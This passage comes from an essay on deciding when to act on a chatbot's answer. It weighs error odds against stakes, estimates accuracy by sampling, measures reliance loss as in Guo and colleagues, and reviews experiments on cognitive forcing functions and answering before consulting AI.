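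Challenging the model doesn't raise the odds enough to justify acting on its answer about either the deadline or the dose. A user should act when the odds that the answer is right, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), exceed *L* ÷ *B*. The odds are 9 to 1 for the deadline and must reach 30 to 1; for the dose, they are 19 to 1 and must reach 1,000 to 1. If the model keeps its answer when challenged, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.6 (0.95 ÷ 0.60), and even that is slightly too high. In the earlier experiments, the figure was about 1.5 for Qwen3-4B and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. An outside check that confirms 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones would multiply the odds by 95, enough for both decisions, provided it doesn't share the model's errors.

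Challenging the model can change the decision about the quiz answer, because if the model withdraws the answer, the probability that it is correct falls below 50%. But the model would withdraw its answer only about 10% of the time, so the average gain from challenging it is less than two cents.

A challenge is more useful when the user's confidence is just below the threshold for acting and a check is expensive. If *B* is $100 and *L* is $400, the threshold is 80%. Someone who is 75% sure should not act, but if the model keeps its answer when challenged, the probability rises to 83% and they should act. The challenge is worth about $11, compared with $75 for a perfect check, so the challenge is the better choice only if the check costs more than about $64.

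### Believing an answer and acting on it

The parent can reasonably believe that the dose is right and still refuse to give it. People can also act on answers they don't believe. If a chatbot suggests restarting a router, that takes two minutes and might save an hour on the phone, so it is worth trying even with a 5% chance of success. Huemer's advice to believe what most experts think therefore doesn't settle what to do.

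Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what a person knows or only how they should act. In one example, Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago, and correctly concludes that it will be open this Saturday. In the first version of the story, it would not matter if the bank were closed, but in the second she must deposit a mortgage payment by Sunday. Many people feel that she knows the bank will be open in the first version but not in the second, although her evidence is the same in both.

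Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, calls the traditional view purist because it treats knowledge as independent of practical concerns. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment hold that higher stakes can make it harder to know something. Boyd, in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action*, objects that a central argument for this view conflates two kinds of requirement, only one of which concerns knowing. According to Navarro (2016), in *Acting in Order to Know, Knowing in Order to Act*, Ernest Sosa distinguishes knowledge "full stop" from "actionable knowledge", which does depend on practical factors.

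Chatbot users don't have to settle this dispute, but they need to separate deciding whether to believe an answer from deciding whether to act on it. Someone who acts on a doubtful answer because a form is due still doesn't know whether it is true, and shouldn't pass it on to a colleague as fact.

### Where does the probability come from?

A user with no record of a model's answers can start with published error rates for similar questions, such as the leading model's 87% accuracy on the hard factual questions it attempted, or the results of a newspaper's test of chatbots on tax returns. The user then has to adjust for differences between their question and those tested, such as missing facts or a new rule.

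Information about where a model tends to fail seems more useful than a general reminder that it can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which such information helped people find errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three areas. By contrast, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. The evidence is limited, and none of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed tested whether people scrutinise some subjects more than others.

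Someone who often asks similar questions can estimate *p* by checking a sample of the answers in full, or paying an expert to do so. They should choose the sample at random, because answers that look suspicious or are easy to check aren't typical. If 24 of 30 answers are right, the best estimate of *p* is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 63% and 90%.

Finding no errors in a small sample of a model's answers does not rule out a substantial error rate. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of getting *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 30 right answers, an error rate of 10% is therefore still possible. To show that the model was reliable enough, the user would need an unbroken run of about 90 right answers for the filing deadline and about 3,000 for the drug dose, so it is much easier to check the one answer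 that matters.

Sampling makes more sense for an office that asks a chatbot to summarise contracts every day, since it can spread the effort over thousands of answers. The sample has to resemble the questions people will actually ask, and the office needs a new sample when the developer replaces the model.

A rough estimate is often enough, because a precise figure matters only near the threshold. The quiz answer is worth repeating at any probability above 50%, and no realistic estimate would justify relying on the chatbot for the dose.

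### Measuring reliance by what it costs

Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong, even if the answer was probable and the user followed the action threshold perfectly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure that separates the mistake of following the AI too often or too seldom from the mistake of following it on the wrong occasions.

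They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and calculate three scores besides the person's own:

- **The baseline** is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own first answer.
- **The benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the information available in each case.
- **The constrained benchmark** is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

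The gap between the two benchmarks is the reliance loss. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's score is the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on seven. Always following the AI would score 7, which is the baseline, and a reader who could tell exactly when it was right would score 10, which is the benchmark. The person follows the AI eight times, once too often, so the best they could score is 9. They actually score 7, because they follow it on six of the seven questions it got right and two of the three it got wrong. Measured against the 3-point gap between baseline and benchmark, their reliance loss is one third, (10 − 9) ÷ 3, and their discrimination loss is two thirds, (9 − 7) ÷ 3. Persuading them to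 trust the AI a little less would fix the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions. Participants relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, about spotting fake hotel reviews, always following the AI would have beaten the participants' performance in every condition, because the AI was much better at the task than they were.

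The benchmark may be too high for unverifiable claims, because reaching it would require a person to use every clue in the available information about which answer is right. Guo and colleagues got the same results with a less demanding version. Still, a person who lacks the expertise to use that information can't avoid some of the discrimination loss.

### Answering first and slowing down

Cognitive forcing functions are design methods intended to make people think harder before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an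 explanation immediately.

When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing methods. The forcing methods also raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but 49% of people without any AI chose correctly.

Overall accuracy barely changed, at 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. The improvement when the AI was wrong must therefore have been offset by a drop when it was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. That trade is worthwhile if accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a right answer. People also found the forcing methods more complex, and the benefits went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

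Answering first can also make people use good advice more. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested 130 people on two puzzles, including the bat-and-ball question. Those without help got 33% right, and those with immediate access to ChatGPT got 49%. Those invited to answer first got 38% right alone and 67% after they could consult ChatGPT. They also used twice as many prompts per person as the group with immediate access. ChatGPT was always right in this experiment, so consulting it more could only help, but doing so might cause harm when its answer is wrong.

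People may abandon an answer even after committing to it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered difficult questions, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answered again. On law school admission questions, those who received the advice without any safeguard relied on bad advice 56% of the time. A one-sentence reminder to verify the information reduced this to 44% without making people reject more good advice. The reminder did not significantly help when people had to estimate quantities. On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

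Other attempts have had mixed results:

- *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that forced pauses reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy when people's trust in the AI was high. An "AI is thinking" message did not reduce under-reliance.
- *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.
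- *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can make over-reliance worse, partly because doctors grow tired of alerts.

The kind of question used to prompt users to think also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some containing errors. People over-relied on the AI less when questioned about the plan's assumptions than when questioned about what would happen if a step changed, but not significantly less than when given no questions. They nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful.

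A question about assumptions might have helped the employee, but a 30-second wait would have given them little to think about because they knew no tax law.

### Does anyone decide this way?

People can roughly follow the rule without assigning a dollar value to a fever before asking a chatbot about it, and there is some evidence that doctors do. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of a patient with a 50% chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. All of them would treat the patient when the benefit of treatment was large compared with its harms, 98% would in the standard case, and 39% would when the benefit was small. The probability was the same each time, so they were responding to the benefits and harms of treatment.

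The doctors did not follow the formula exactly. The researchers calculated that treatment was the better choice even in the last case, so the 61% who withheld it were more cautious than the formula implied. A model that also included intuition and anticipated regret fitted their decisions better. Most of these doctors knew something about decision analysis, so chatbot users may be less sensitive to the stakes.

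The simplest substitute for the threshold is to ask "What happens if this is wrong, and could I undo it?" before asking whether a claim is right. Instead of using the formula for a check, users can make a habit of looking up a claim whenever a mistake would clearly be worse than the effort of searching. The best time to check is just before a step that is hard to reverse, such as signing, paying or taking a pill.

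People seem to respond to how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A direct link to the relevant page may therefore help users more than advice to be careful.

Users who know something about the subject can also write down their own answer before asking, then see whether the model disagrees. The forcing experiments moderately support this habit, but it doesn't help someone who would only be guessing. If users can't check the answer, they can choose the option that would do less harm if the answer were wrong, as the person with the appeal does by filing today. None of these experiments taught people the habits and then followed their everyday use of chatbots, so we don't know how much the habits would help.
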